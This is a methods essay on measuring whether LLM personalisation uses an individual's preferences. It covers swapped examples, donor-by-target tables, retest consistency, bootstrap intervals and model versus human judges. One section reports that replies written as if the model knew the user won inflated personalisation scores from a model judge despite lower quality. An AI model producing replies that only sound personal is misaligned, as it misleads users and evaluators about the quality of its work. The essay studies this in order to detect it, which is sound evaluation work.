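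*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) notes that N two-way choices can distinguish up to 2^N kinds of user. Four choices can distinguish up to 16, but each question that everyone answers alike halves that number.

Disagreement matters in the held-out questions too. Suppose Ana and Ben exchange examples, and the model predicts their answers to the same new two-way questions. Where they agree, the exchange can't change their combined score, because the model makes the same two predictions and the right answer is the same for both. Where they disagree, every right prediction becomes wrong and every wrong one becomes right. If accuracy on those questions was p with their own examples, it is 1 − p after the exchange. Over all held-out questions, the gap is

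own − other's = d × (2p − 1)

where d is the share of held-out questions on which the two people disagree. If they disagree on a quarter of the questions and the model gets 60% of those right, the gap is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 points. Even a perfect model could show a gap of only 25 points.

If Ben chooses as most people do, the majority's answers are identical to his, so replacing them with his own can show no gain, however well the model uses his preferences. This is a good reason to report results separately for people who often disagree with the majority.

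Shuffling Ana's answers changes only half of them on average. Her two As and two Bs can be arranged across the four questions in six ways, one of which is her own set of answers and another Ben's. Shuffling changes even less when one answer is much more common than the others. If 80% of a shopper's ratings are 5s and the rest are 4s, about 68% stay the same on average.

### Shared questionnaires without the swap

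Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on over a million choices by synthetic users, so that it could adapt its replies to a new user from a few labelled pairs. They tested it on 50 people, who first chose between two replies to each of nine questions. For another 11 questions, the participants compared a reply written with their nine choices in the prompt with a reply from a baseline model. They preferred the personalised reply 68.2% of the time when the baseline was the original model, and 72.3% of the time when it was a model fine-tuned on varied replies from the training data.

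Neither baseline received any choices, whether the participant's own or someone else's, so the win rates combine the effect of personal examples with whatever the model learned in training about replies that most people like.

The study's tests with 1,500 synthetic users suggest that this general part is large. With GPT-4o as the judge, the personalised model beat the original in 82.6% of comparisons. A model trained on users' pooled choices, with no information about the individual, beat the original in 72.4%. The pooled model therefore achieved more than two thirds of the personalised model's lead over 50% without personal examples. With four labelled pairs instead of eight, the personalised model won 72.1% and had no advantage over the pooled one. The original model won 63.2% when a user's choices were added to its prompt.

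A better baseline for the human study would be the same personalised model given another participant's nine choices. These choices have already been collected, but participants would have to compare more replies. Singh and colleagues describe the nine pairs as a fixed set, but they also used participants' age group, continent and gender to choose questions. If the first nine questions varied with these traits, the model could infer something about the person from the questions alone, so choices should be swapped only between participants who saw the same questions.

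*FaST* gives every simulated user in a dataset the same questions. In its DnD dataset, 10 fantasy characters each choose one of three actions in 129 situations. In its ELIP dataset, eight users each choose one of four replies to 100 questions. The eight users cover every combination of three preferences: simple or expert, brief or detailed, and funny or cold. GPT-4o made all the choices using user descriptions that the tested models never saw.

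The zero-shot prompt contained only the new question. The many-shot prompt added the user's choices for about half of the questionnaire (64 situations or 50 questions). The table shows the percentage of new questions for which two small models picked the user's choice.

| | DnD | ELIP |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, many-shot | 40.9 | 26.8 |
| Phi-4-Mini, many-shot | 45.5 | 30.0 |
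| Reward model with 20 learned weights per user | 69.4 | 75.3 |

The last row shows that the choices contained plenty of usable information, but the prompted models mostly failed to extract it. They even struggled with questions whose answers were in the prompt. Llama gave the listed answer to only 52.5% of these questions on DnD and 41.9% on ELIP. *FaST*'s explanation is that choosing an option by its number is an unnatural task for a language model.

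When Llama wrote its own replies instead, the many-shot prompt beat the zero-shot prompt in 73.6% of comparisons on DnD and 66.3% on ELIP, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. But the many-shot prompt showed only replies the user chose, all written by GPT-4o, and a small model may write better after reading 50 such replies regardless of who chose them.

*FaST* doesn't test what happens when the model receives another user's answers, although the shared questionnaire would make this easy. ELIP even contains an exact opposite for every user. If a model that receives the opposite user's choices still writes replies that suit the target user, it hasn't learned much from the choices.

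### Changing the labels but not the text

In PersonalLLM, the benchmark of simulated users by Zollo and colleagues, an earlier experiment manipulated the labels directly. For each past question, the prompt contained one of the following:

- the user's favourite and least-liked replies, labelled correctly;
- only the favourite;
- only the least-liked reply, labelled correctly;
- only the least-liked reply, mislabelled as the favourite.

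Favourites alone worked best. Adding the least-liked replies to them made the results worse, so the model apparently struggled to learn from the contrast.

The mislabelled condition, which still beat a zero-shot prompt, is a kind of reversal, but it can't isolate individual taste. For about half of the questions, most of the simulated users had the same favourite reply, so a false label often contradicts a shared preference as well as a personal one. The experiment lacks a condition that uses another user's favourites for the same past questions. Adding it would require no new annotation, because the reward models that make up the simulated users had already scored every reply.

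Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, studied reward models trained to judge replies for a particular user, given some of the user's past choices. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in selected past pairs without changing any text, and found that only 14.05% of initially correct predictions changed on average.

The models did use the examples. On one dataset, including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48.4% to 97.1% for a Qwen model and from 49.6% to 99.8% for a Llama model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. This is plausible, and scores near 100% on training data also suggest some memorisation. A common questionnaire would stop models from identifying users by their questions, because the questions would be the same for everyone.

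Few-shot prompting without training may behave differently. Two experiments can't settle whether it does, because Min and colleagues tested random labels on ordinary classification, and Wu and colleagues' recombined examples changed the text as well.

### Limits of common questions and reversed answers

Asking everyone the same questions can miss what matters to a particular person. Grog, one of the DnD characters, is an aggressive half-orc barbarian, and the available actions were probably too tactful for him. The actions he chose scored 2.87 out of 5 for fit with his character, against an average of 3.46 for all characters, because he was often picking the option he disliked least. Similarly, a shopper who cares mainly about late delivery may look average on ten questions about sound quality. If swapping this shopper's answers changes nothing, the questions may be the cause, rather than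 the model.

Reversed answers may not describe a plausible person. Reversing all four of Ana's answers produces someone who likes dense paragraphs and rude replies, and a model may reasonably treat such answers as mistakes. Reversing only her answers about the sky and Lisbon produces exactly Ben's answers. It is therefore better to reverse only answers on which participants differ, and to check that a real participant gave much the same answers. When a question has three or more unordered options, an answer has no single opposite, so using another participant's answers is a better test.

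*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) avoids implausible users by making preferences arbitrary. Users who write enthusiastically may prefer persuasive replies in one run of the simulation and the reverse in another. Because each preference is equally likely to point either way, a model that ignores the user's history gains as much on some users as it loses on others, so its expected score is exactly zero. With Qwen-3.5-27B, the best method, which predicts a style instruction from the history, did better than the non-personalised model for 1.79 times as many users as it did worse. The random assignment makes the simulation less realistic, however, because it removes any real connection between how people write and what they like.

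A model may also follow reversed labels without representing a preference. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment in which hateful texts were labelled "non-hate". All the models learned such swapped labels to some degree from the examples alone. They had learned which label went with which kind of text, and the task didn't involve anyone's preferences. Likewise, a model could learn from Ana's choices to pick the shorter reply, and its predictions would reverse when her answers did.

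A model may still be using the labels even if flipping them doesn't reverse its predictions. In Krishna Kumar's film-review test, the flipped examples made the model's predictions unreliable but did not reverse them. Researchers should therefore compare performance with reversed answers to performance with the original answers and with no examples, rather than only counting complete reversals.

### Transfer to new topics

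Testing on new topics helps separate copying from inference, because the prompt contains no similar question whose answer the model could copy. Suppose the model sees Ana's four choices and must predict whether she would prefer a half-hour museum tour or a three-hour one. If it predicts the short tour from Ana's answers and the long one from Ben's, it has connected chatbot replies with museum tours through something more general, such as a preference for brevity. The model could still be using a crude rule about length, so a good test uses several topics in which the preference takes different forms.

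If the advantage of a person's own answers disappears on new topics, the language model may have been copying. Or Ana's taste in chatbot replies may simply not predict her taste in museum tours. To tell these apart, the researcher needs to check whether people's answers in one area predict their answers in the other, for example by fitting a simple statistical model to data from many participants.

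*PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer with synthetic preferences. The model chose among four options, using a prompt that contained preferences from other areas that didn't directly answer the question. In one condition, all five preferences shared the personality trait behind the correct answer, such as introversion. In another, they reflected a mixture of traits. The table shows accuracy in per cent on an existing benchmark, PrefEval, and on a new dataset built around personality traits.

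| Preferences in the prompt | PrefEval | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 25.75 |
| Five from mixed traits | 67.50 | 29.25 |
| Five sharing the relevant trait | 82.50 | 63.00 |

On PrefEval, mixed preferences produced 21 of the 36 points gained, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on the right trait. On the new dataset, they produced only 3.5 of 37 points, which shows that a model can carry a preference from one area to another when the two are connected. But Zhao and colleagues built in that connection by writing the new dataset's preferences and questions around the traits, and real people are less consistent.

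The largest test with real people began with a questionnaire of more than 500 questions about personality, economic choices and other matters, the same for everyone. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 1,784 people who had completed it took part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy and luxury goods. A language model then predicted each person's new answers. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the answer scale. The correlation measures whether people predicted to give higher answers than others did so.

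| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of a person's answers to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar result for simulations built from the same questionnaire, where accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's answers.

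But accuracy is a poor measure of individual differences, because a model can score well by staying close to the typical answer. Even random answers reach an accuracy of 0.629. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that models predicting personality scores can have a low average error while staying close to what is typical of the population. The correlations in Peng and colleagues' study suggest that the earlier answers carried some individual information beyond demographics, though not much. Swapping the earlier answers between people with the same demographic profile would test this directly.

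## From score differences to an individual effect

The swaps and shared sets described so far are parts of one larger comparison, in which a researcher tries every person's examples on every person's questions. By arranging the scores in a table, the researcher can separate the benefit of using a person's own examples from the effects of good examples and easy questions.

### The donor-by-target table

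Suppose three people, A, B and C, each supply a few examples and some held-out answers. The table's rows show whose examples are in the prompt, and its columns show whose held-out answers the model predicts. Each entry is the model's accuracy in per cent.

| Examples from | A's answers | B's answers | C's answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
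| C | 75 | 65 | 85 | 75 |
| Average | 75 | 65 | 75 | 71.7 |

The scores with each user's own examples lie on the diagonal (80, 70 and 85) and average 78.3. The other six scores average 68.3, and the model averages 65 with no examples. The total gain of 13.3 points therefore consists of a generic example effect of 3.3 points and a user-specific gain of 10 points.

C's examples are unusually helpful to everyone, and B is hard to predict whoever the donor is. Neither fact distorts the 10-point gap, because each donor and each target accounts for a third of the scores on the diagonal and a third of those off it. If C's examples raised every target's score by another 6 points, both averages would rise by 2 points and the gap would stay the same.

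The score for donor i and target j is m + a_i + b_j + c_ij, where m is the overall average, a_i is how helpful the donor's examples are in general, b_j is how easy the target is to predict, and c_ij is how well the donor's examples suit the target. Subtracting the off-diagonal average from the diagonal average removes m, a and b. The remaining c terms include everything that a person's examples share with that person's questions, including subject matter, so the donors may still need matching.

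Differences in example quality cancel out across the whole table, but not for one person. If we compare each person's score using their own examples with their average score using the other two donors' examples, A and B gain 7.5 points each and C gains 15. C's gain is twice as large only because C's examples are better for everybody. After we adjust for the row and column averages, each person gains 10 points.

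A shared set from a single donor has a similar problem. If everyone gets B's examples, the shared-set average is 70 and the user-specific gain appears to be 78.3 − 70 = 8.3 points. But B gets B's own examples in both conditions, so B's difference is zero and lowers the average. Leaving B out as a target gives 82.5 − 70 = 12.5 points. This differs from 10 because B's examples are less helpful than the average of A's and C's. If the donor is left out each time, using A's examples as the shared set also gives 12.5 points, and using C's gives 5. The three estimates average 10.

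Filling the whole table for 200 people would require testing 40,000 donor-target pairs. A derangement tests only 200 of the off-diagonal pairs, but it uses every donor and every target once, so the same effects cancel.

When everyone has answered the same questions, the table requires no extra model runs, because a prediction made from one person's data can be scored against anyone's answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, did this with GPT-4.1's predictions for the studies by Peng and colleagues. They subtracted the average human answer to each question and correlated the predictions with what remained. The squared correlation was 4.44% when each prediction was matched to the right person, and never exceeded 0.036% in 10,000 random reassignments within each study. The predictions therefore contained some information about individuals, but only a little.

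### Knowing people in general and knowing one person

Psychologists had the same difficulty when they studied how well people judge one another. Cronbach (1954) analysed it in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1955. In these studies, a judge predicts how several other people will answer a questionnaire, and the researcher measures the average squared error of the predictions. Cronbach showed that this error is the sum of four parts, which measure different abilities.

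| Component | What the judge has to know | With product ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The overall level of the answers | Ratings average about 4, not 3 |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which questions get higher answers from people in general | Most people prefer these headphones to those |
| Differential elevation | Which people give higher answers in general | This shopper is harsher than most |
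| Differential accuracy | How a person's answer to a particular question differs from what the other three would suggest | This shopper likes heavy headphones, which most people dislike |

To see where the parts come from, write e_pq for the error in predicting person p's answer to question q. With bars for averages,

e_pq = ē + (ē_q − ē) + (ē_p − ē) + the remainder

and if everyone answers every question, the mean of e² is the sum of the mean squares of these four terms, in the order of the table.

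Elevation and stereotype accuracy, where "stereotype" means the typical answer, require no knowledge of the individual. If the researcher matches each person's predictions to someone else, these two parts don't change, because the average prediction for each question stays the same. With squared error as the score, the difference between right and wrong assignments therefore comes only from the other two parts, differential elevation and differential accuracy.

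Cronbach illustrated this with eight job candidates who interviewed one another and then predicted each other's answers to eight questions. The candidates were fairly good at predicting which questions would get higher answers, with an average correlation of about 0.7. Their correlations for telling people apart were mostly low, though positive. Cronbach pointed out that eight people are too few to support a general conclusion.

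The algebra also shows that a judge who knows something true about individuals can make larger errors by using that knowledge than by ignoring it. Suppose a teacher estimates pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of 16, and the estimates correlate 0.4 with the real scores. If the estimates vary as widely as the real IQs, the typical error is 17.5 points. Giving every pupil the class average would reduce it to 16. The error is smallest, at 14.7 points, when the estimates vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.4 × 16 = 6.4.

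A language model can make the same mistake by inferring too much from five reviews, and its predictions may then be worse than with no examples.

Psychologists now often call the two kinds of knowledge normative and distinctive accuracy. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains that most people resemble the average person, so someone who knows only what people are typically like can seem to understand an individual.

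Ahn and colleagues found this pattern in language models. Their baseline used nothing about the individual and predicted each person's answer as the average of other people's answers to the same question. It did better than the models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on 100-point accuracy scales. The comparison was uneven, though, because the models hadn't seen the other people's answers.

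In one of the datasets, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let Ahn and colleagues estimate how much of the variation around each question's average was stable. The stable part was 61.2%, with 6.4 points from people's general tendency to answer high or low and 54.8 from their reactions to particular questions. GPT-4.1-mini, given a person's answers to other questions, recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the specific reactions.

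The model recovered 13.4 points of the variation on ten questions about support for policies, but 0.4 points on 29 other questions, although people's specific reactions were about equally stable in both sets of questions. The earlier answers may have had little bearing on the other 29 questions, or the model may have failed to detect the connection.

### How much disagreement there is to predict

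If everyone would choose the same reply, no one's examples can produce a user-specific gain. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much users disagreed in three collections of pairwise choices before testing personalisation methods on them.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs on which at least 30% of users dissent | Users' agreement with the majority |
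|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

On TL;DR, always predicting the majority's choice is right 81 to 87% of the time, so even perfect knowledge of a person could add only 13 to 19 points. Nearly all the methods, personalised or not, performed about equally there. Where users strongly disagreed, the differences between methods reached 36%.

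Few-shot prompting was the exception on TL;DR, where it did worse. With the user's three most relevant past choices in the prompt, accuracy was close to random guessing on all three datasets. Dong and colleagues attributed this to the limits of their 7-billion-parameter model. So disagreement makes a user-specific gain possible, but a model may still fail to achieve it.

On PersonalLLM, where the range is wide, one simulated user agrees with the majority only a third of the time, so examples with majority labels would mostly mislead a model about this user. This would be easy to miss in an average over eight users.

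People who often disagree with others have the most to gain from personal examples, but they are also harder to predict. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms, none of them a prompted language model, on 46 datasets of individual people's ratings of texts. The error rose by 0.025 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation increase in a person's disagreement with the other annotators. The error is the mean squared error divided by the square of the scale's range, so an increase of 0.025 is 250 squared points on a 100-point scale.

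The study can't show whether these people had unusual tastes or were just careless, because both produce disagreement. The difference matters because a model can learn only the unusual tastes. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question again.

### How consistently people answer

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences.

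The 68% limits how well any model could do, but it isn't the limit itself. Suppose a person leans towards one reply in every pair and chooses it 80% of the time. Two independent choices will then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, yet a model that knew every leaning would be right 80% of the time. If the person were instead certain about 36% of pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, the choices would also agree 68% of the time, but the best possible accuracy would be only 68%. So a retest agreement of 68% puts the ceiling somewhere between 68 and 80%. (If people remember their earlier choices, the true ceiling is lower.)

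Inconsistency also makes people look more different than they are. If five annotators with identical tastes judged every pair, and each picked the wrong reply by accident one time in eight, they would disagree on about 49% of pairs, the same share as in TL;DR. But two or more would dissent on only about 12% of pairs. In TL;DR that share is 27%, which suggests either real differences in taste or some pairs that are especially close. Dong and colleagues couldn't measure consistency on TL;DR because nobody had judged the same pair twice. Simulated users are perfectly consistent by construction, so results with them don't reflect this limit.

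The remedy is to repeat a small share of the questions. *RobotEQ 3.0* repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to consistent participants when averaging results across people. The weighting reduces noise but also shifts the average towards people who are easier to predict. It seems better to also report the unweighted average, alongside the retest agreement.

### Putting an interval on the gain

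Suppose a model is right on 710 of 1,000 held-out answers with people's own examples and on 680 with a shared set. If we treat these as separate tests, the 3-point gain has a 95% interval from −1 to 7. But both conditions used the same questions, so we can compare them question by question. Suppose that on 80 questions the model was right only with the person's own examples, and on 50 it was right only with the shared set. The other 870 questions don't affect the difference, and the interval narrows to between 0.8 and 5.2.

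This is a paired comparison, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for evaluating language models. Averaging over several outputs per question reduces the standard error further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 problems, where pairing and averaging together reduce the standard error of a difference to 1 or 2 points.

The interval from 0.8 to 5.2 is still too narrow if the 1,000 answers came from 100 people with ten answers each. If a person's examples help with one of their questions, they will tend to help with the others, so ten answers from one person provide less evidence than ten answers from ten people. With a correlation of 0.2 between the same person's score differences, the interval becomes −0.7 to 6.7 and the gain is no longer significant.

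The usual solution is to resample users instead of answers. *Not All Is Lost* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. group all the results by held-out user;
2. draw the same number of users at random, with replacement, and keep every result for each user drawn;
3. compute the average difference;
4. repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

How much this widens the interval depends on the data. When *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) resampled groups of six related comparisons instead of single comparisons, its intervals became 11 to 27% wider. In the invented case, the interval grows by about two thirds.

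Adding more users therefore improves precision more than asking each user more questions. In the same invented case, tripling the number of questions per person would shrink the standard error by only 10%, while tripling the number of people would shrink it by 42%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points, a researcher would need about 315 people with ten questions each. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes a calculator for such sample sizes and corrects for multiple comparisons.

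In a donor-by-target table, each person affects both a row and a column, so the resampling should draw people and take their rows and columns together. If it draws someone twice, it must exclude any cell in which one copy is the donor for the other, because that cell holds an own-examples score.

The interval should also reflect the chance variation that comes from the choice of examples and donors. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) resamples random seeds and users independently, which covers both kinds of variation. Some of its simulated users were built from just eight profiles, and the paper notes that resampling users within those profiles doesn't show what would happen with new profiles, a limit that applies to most simulations.

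Resampling works poorly with very few draws. Romanova and colleagues had three training runs for each condition, which can be resampled in only ten distinct ways, so they also reported intervals based on the spread between runs. These intervals were usually wider.

### When there is no significant difference

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the gain is zero. In the invented example, the interval of −0.7 to 6.7 points is compatible with no user-specific gain, but also with a gain of 6 points, twice the estimate.

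To show that there is no worthwhile gain, a researcher must decide beforehand how small a gain would be too small to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence bounds to test whether a model's behaviour has changed. If a company decides that a gain of under 1 point wouldn't justify storing histories, it can conclude that it doesn't need them only if the whole interval lies below 1 point.

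Romanova and colleagues' intervals for new journalists are too wide to meet this standard, and they warn against reading them as an equivalence test.

By contrast, Lowmanstone and colleagues' result on the amount of data is informative even though it isn't statistically significant. They had expected larger errors for people who had rated fewer texts. The estimated increase was 0.001 per standard deviation, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.003, so even the upper end is about an eighth of the effect of disagreement. However, they compared different people, who may have differed in other ways, and didn't test whether more data from the same person would help.

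Another useful check is a comparison whose true difference is known to be zero. *A Calibrated Instrument* does this with two samples from the same model. For few-shot prompting, a researcher could run the own-examples condition twice and analyse the runs as if they were different conditions. If this produces a significant gain much more often than 5% of the time, the intervals are too narrow.

### Whether a few users get most of the gain

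An average gain of 10 points could mean that everyone gains a little or that a few people gain a lot. Romanova and colleagues examined how the effect of using a journalist's own history instead of a random user's varied across users. The benefit seems concentrated in a small minority. The tenth of users with the largest effects accounted for 51% of the total, counting both gains and losses. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the effects are the same size and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of the total, was 0.761.

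But each journalist had only about five test articles. With exactly five, a person's measured effect must be a multiple of 20 points. Even if everyone's true gain were 10 points, many people would show no effect and a few would show a large one.

To find out how much concentration this alone would produce, the researchers pooled the results for all articles and randomly reassigned them, keeping the number per journalist the same. This shuffling gives every journalist the same underlying effect, and it produced an average Gini coefficient of 0.758. The observed coefficient of 0.761 is almost the same, so it is not evidence that a few journalists get most of the gain. When the researchers instead randomly swapped the two conditions' results within each article, which removes any average effect, the coefficient was 0.791.

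Another measure gave weak evidence of real variation. The standard deviation of the effects across users was 32.3 points, against 29.4 in the shuffled data. It exceeded the shuffled value in all six runs, which covered two model sizes, but the excess was significant in only three, even before correcting for multiple tests. Taken at face value, the excess would mean that true effects vary between users with a standard deviation of very roughly 15 points. Some of this variation could come from the donors, since each journalist was paired with just one, and some will have had a worse match than others.

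Identifying which individuals benefit would take far more questions per person. If the two conditions give different results on a quarter of the questions, measuring one person's gain to within 10 points requires about 100 questions.

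## Open-ended answers and who judges them

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers could score the model against a recorded answer, such as a star rating. When someone asks a chatbot what to do in Lisbon, there is no such answer, because users read a chatbot's replies rather than write them. Someone has to judge whether the reply suits the target user, so the result depends on the judge as well as the model.

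Researchers can do without a judge by comparing the model's text with something the user wrote, as LaMP does with headlines. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, and found that 14 did this. They point out in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* that this method assumes a model can't write anything better for users than they would have written themselves. Another 17 papers used language models as judges, but only ten of these checked whether the judge was reliable. Only two of the 31 included a study with real end users.

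### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | What the judge can assess | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The target user | Whether the reply suits them, including tastes that no record shows | Expensive, and may guess which reply is the personalised one |
| Another person | Whether the reply is good in general and seems to fit a description | Has to guess what the user would like |
| A model that sees the profile | Whether the reply agrees with the profile | May reward a reply for repeating the profile |
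| A model that doesn't see the profile | Whether the reply is good in general | Can't tell whom the reply is for |

A profile-blind judge can't measure fit, but it can measure whether personalisation has made the replies worse for everyone else.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared human judges with model judges. Five models each wrote personalised replies using facts about real chatbot users, and three paid annotators compared these with generic replies. They rated 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than the generic ones. A poor choice of facts can't explain this result, because the annotators had already picked out the facts they considered relevant.

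All the model judges gave higher ratings than the annotators did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with the annotators' at only about 0.37. But the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325, so strangers don't agree much about what someone else would like either. Zhang and colleagues write that the user should ideally be the judge.

### Replies that only sound personal

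Spohn and colleagues, whose benchmark gives simulated users arbitrary preferences, also tested which replies a model judge rates highly. They had Qwen3.5-27B answer 100 questions without any information about a user, and in one condition they told it to write as if it knew the user well. A second model rated the replies from 1 to 10, either without a user profile or with one that Qwen had not seen.

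| Instruction to the writer | General quality | Personalisation, no profile | Personalisation, list of style traits | Personalisation, written persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| Write as if you know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |

(An average of 0.81 is impossible on a scale that starts at 1, so some of the scores must have been zeros.)

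Pretending to know the user raised the personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89, even though the replies were worse overall. Giving the judge a persona greatly lowered the scores, but pretending to know the user still more than doubled them.

Spohn and colleagues solve this by asking the judge about one narrow trait at a time, such as how persuasive a reply is, and reversing half the scores at random. A reversed score of s counts as 11 − s, so any reply written without knowledge of the user has an expected score of 5.5. In this experiment, all three conditions scored between 5.4 and 5.6.

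A judge that sees the same profile as the writer can mistake a mention of the profile for personalisation. Suppose Ana's profile says that she climbs. The writer opens with "As a climber, you'll love Lisbon" and then lists the same sights it gives everyone. The judge finds climbing in both the profile and the reply, and may give the reply a high rating for personalisation.

Zhang and colleagues compared the ratings of replies that mentioned a fact about the user with those of replies that didn't. Several open-weight judges rated replies with mentions clearly higher. Human annotators rated the two kinds of reply almost equally, with a difference of 0.03 on a five-point scale, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated replies with mentions 0.39 lower. Models that mentioned such facts more often in their own replies also tended to favour them more when judging (a rank correlation of 0.90, though from only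 five models). Because the bias varies between judges in direction as well as size, no standard correction would work for all of them.

The judge can also share the writer's errors. When Zhang and colleagues had a model extract facts from real conversations, a common mistake was to infer too much, for example that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. A judge who trusted a profile with this mistake would approve a reply that included some French vocabulary, even though it didn't suit the person.

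### The crossed test

To separate fit from general quality, a researcher can vary the writer's data and the judge's data independently:

1. For each of the target user's questions, the model writes one reply from the user's own examples, one from a shared set and one from another user's examples.
2. A judge who sees the user's true profile compares the replies in pairs.
3. The judge compares the same pairs again with a scrambled profile, such as one belonging to someone else.

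Suppose the replies win this often against the reply from the shared set:

| Reply written from | True profile | Scrambled profile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target user's examples | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Another user's examples | 51% | 52% | −1 point |

The evidence for fit is the interaction of 8 − (−1) = 9 points, which means that replies win more often when the writer and the judge have data from the same person. If the user's examples had only led to better writing, their replies would have won equally often under both profiles. If the true profile had made the judge favour any reply based on one person's examples, the other user's replies would have gained too. This is the same comparison as in the donor-by-target table, with the judge's profile in place of the held-out answers.

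The interaction can also appear when the writer merely echoes details from the profile. A reply that mentions climbing matches Ana's profile and hardly anyone else's, so it also wins more often when judged against her true profile. One solution is to forbid the writer to mention facts about the user. Another is to give the judge a different part of the same person's record. If the writer sees five of Ana's choices and the judge sees five others, a copied detail will rarely match, but a taste for short replies should show up in both sets.

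In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran part of this test. They personalised models by mixing the weights of specialised versions, in proportions estimated from a person's choices between pairs of texts. This isn't few-shot prompting, but the results can be judged in the same way. In each of six pairs of simulated people, both members judged the same outputs from both of their models. All twelve preferred the output of their own model. Echoes are unlikely to explain this, because the method used only the choices, not the descriptions of the simulated people.

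One of the researchers also did the test by hand with image captions, first choosing as someone who wants simple captions for a children's picture book and then as a magazine editor who likes fine prose. The researcher then compared captions for new images without knowing which model had written which. Excluding ties, the picture-book model won 94.7% of comparisons in the first role, and the magazine model won 96.9% in the second. The test can therefore detect fit when tastes are nearly opposite, but this result is weak evidence about ordinary users, because one person who knew the hypothesis played both roles.

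### UXBench Pro

On a larger scale, *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) varied whether the writer and the judge saw a user's profile. Its 1,000 questions came from conversations with a Chinese AI assistant. Each question had a profile of seven coarse facts about the user: age group, region, schooling, stage of life, device price, use of AI and feedback habits. Seven assistants answered every question with and without the profile. The judge was a model trained on real users' preferences between pairs of replies.

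| Profile shown to the judge | Comparisons in which the judge preferred the reply written without a profile |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| Scrambled | about 59.2% |
| True | 54.8% |

Showing the judge the true profile moved the result by 7.7 points, even though the replies stayed the same. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this shift, giving a result of about 59.2%. So roughly 4.4 points depended on the judge having the right profile, and 3.3 points appeared even with a wrong one. Hong and colleagues attribute the shift to the match between user and profile rather than to the presence of profile text, but their figures suggest that both contributed. Matching may account for more than 57% of the shift, because with so few categories a scrambled profile will often be partly right by chance.

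The result shows that a judge who can't see the user's profile rates replies written for that user lower than a judge who can. But even with the true profile, the judge chose the reply written without a profile more often than not. The assistants also never wrote replies from another user's profile, so we can't tell how much they needed the right one.

The average combines groups with very different results. Under the true profile, the personalised reply won 62.8% of the time for users who often gave both positive and negative feedback, but 38.1% for those who gave it occasionally. This gap may reflect what people like, or only how the judge interprets the words "critical" or "silent" in a profile.

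Nobody asked the 1,000 users whether they liked the new replies, so the 54.8% doesn't measure their satisfaction. The best evidence that the judge agrees with real users comes from 800 other pairs of replies where the user's preference was recorded. The judge picked the preferred reply in 76.9% of these pairs when it wasn't given the user's profile and in 81.9% when it was. General-purpose models that had only been prompted to act as judges were right 55 to 65% of the time without the profile.

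Most of the judge's improvement came from pairs in which one reply suited the user's style better. Its accuracy on these pairs rose from 62.0% to 76.0%, but human annotators, who apparently saw no profiles, were right on 80.7% of them. So the profile may mainly have helped the judge detect differences that a stranger could see from the conversation. The pairs also didn't test whether the judge can recognise a reply that an assistant has tailored to a profile.

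### Personalised research reports

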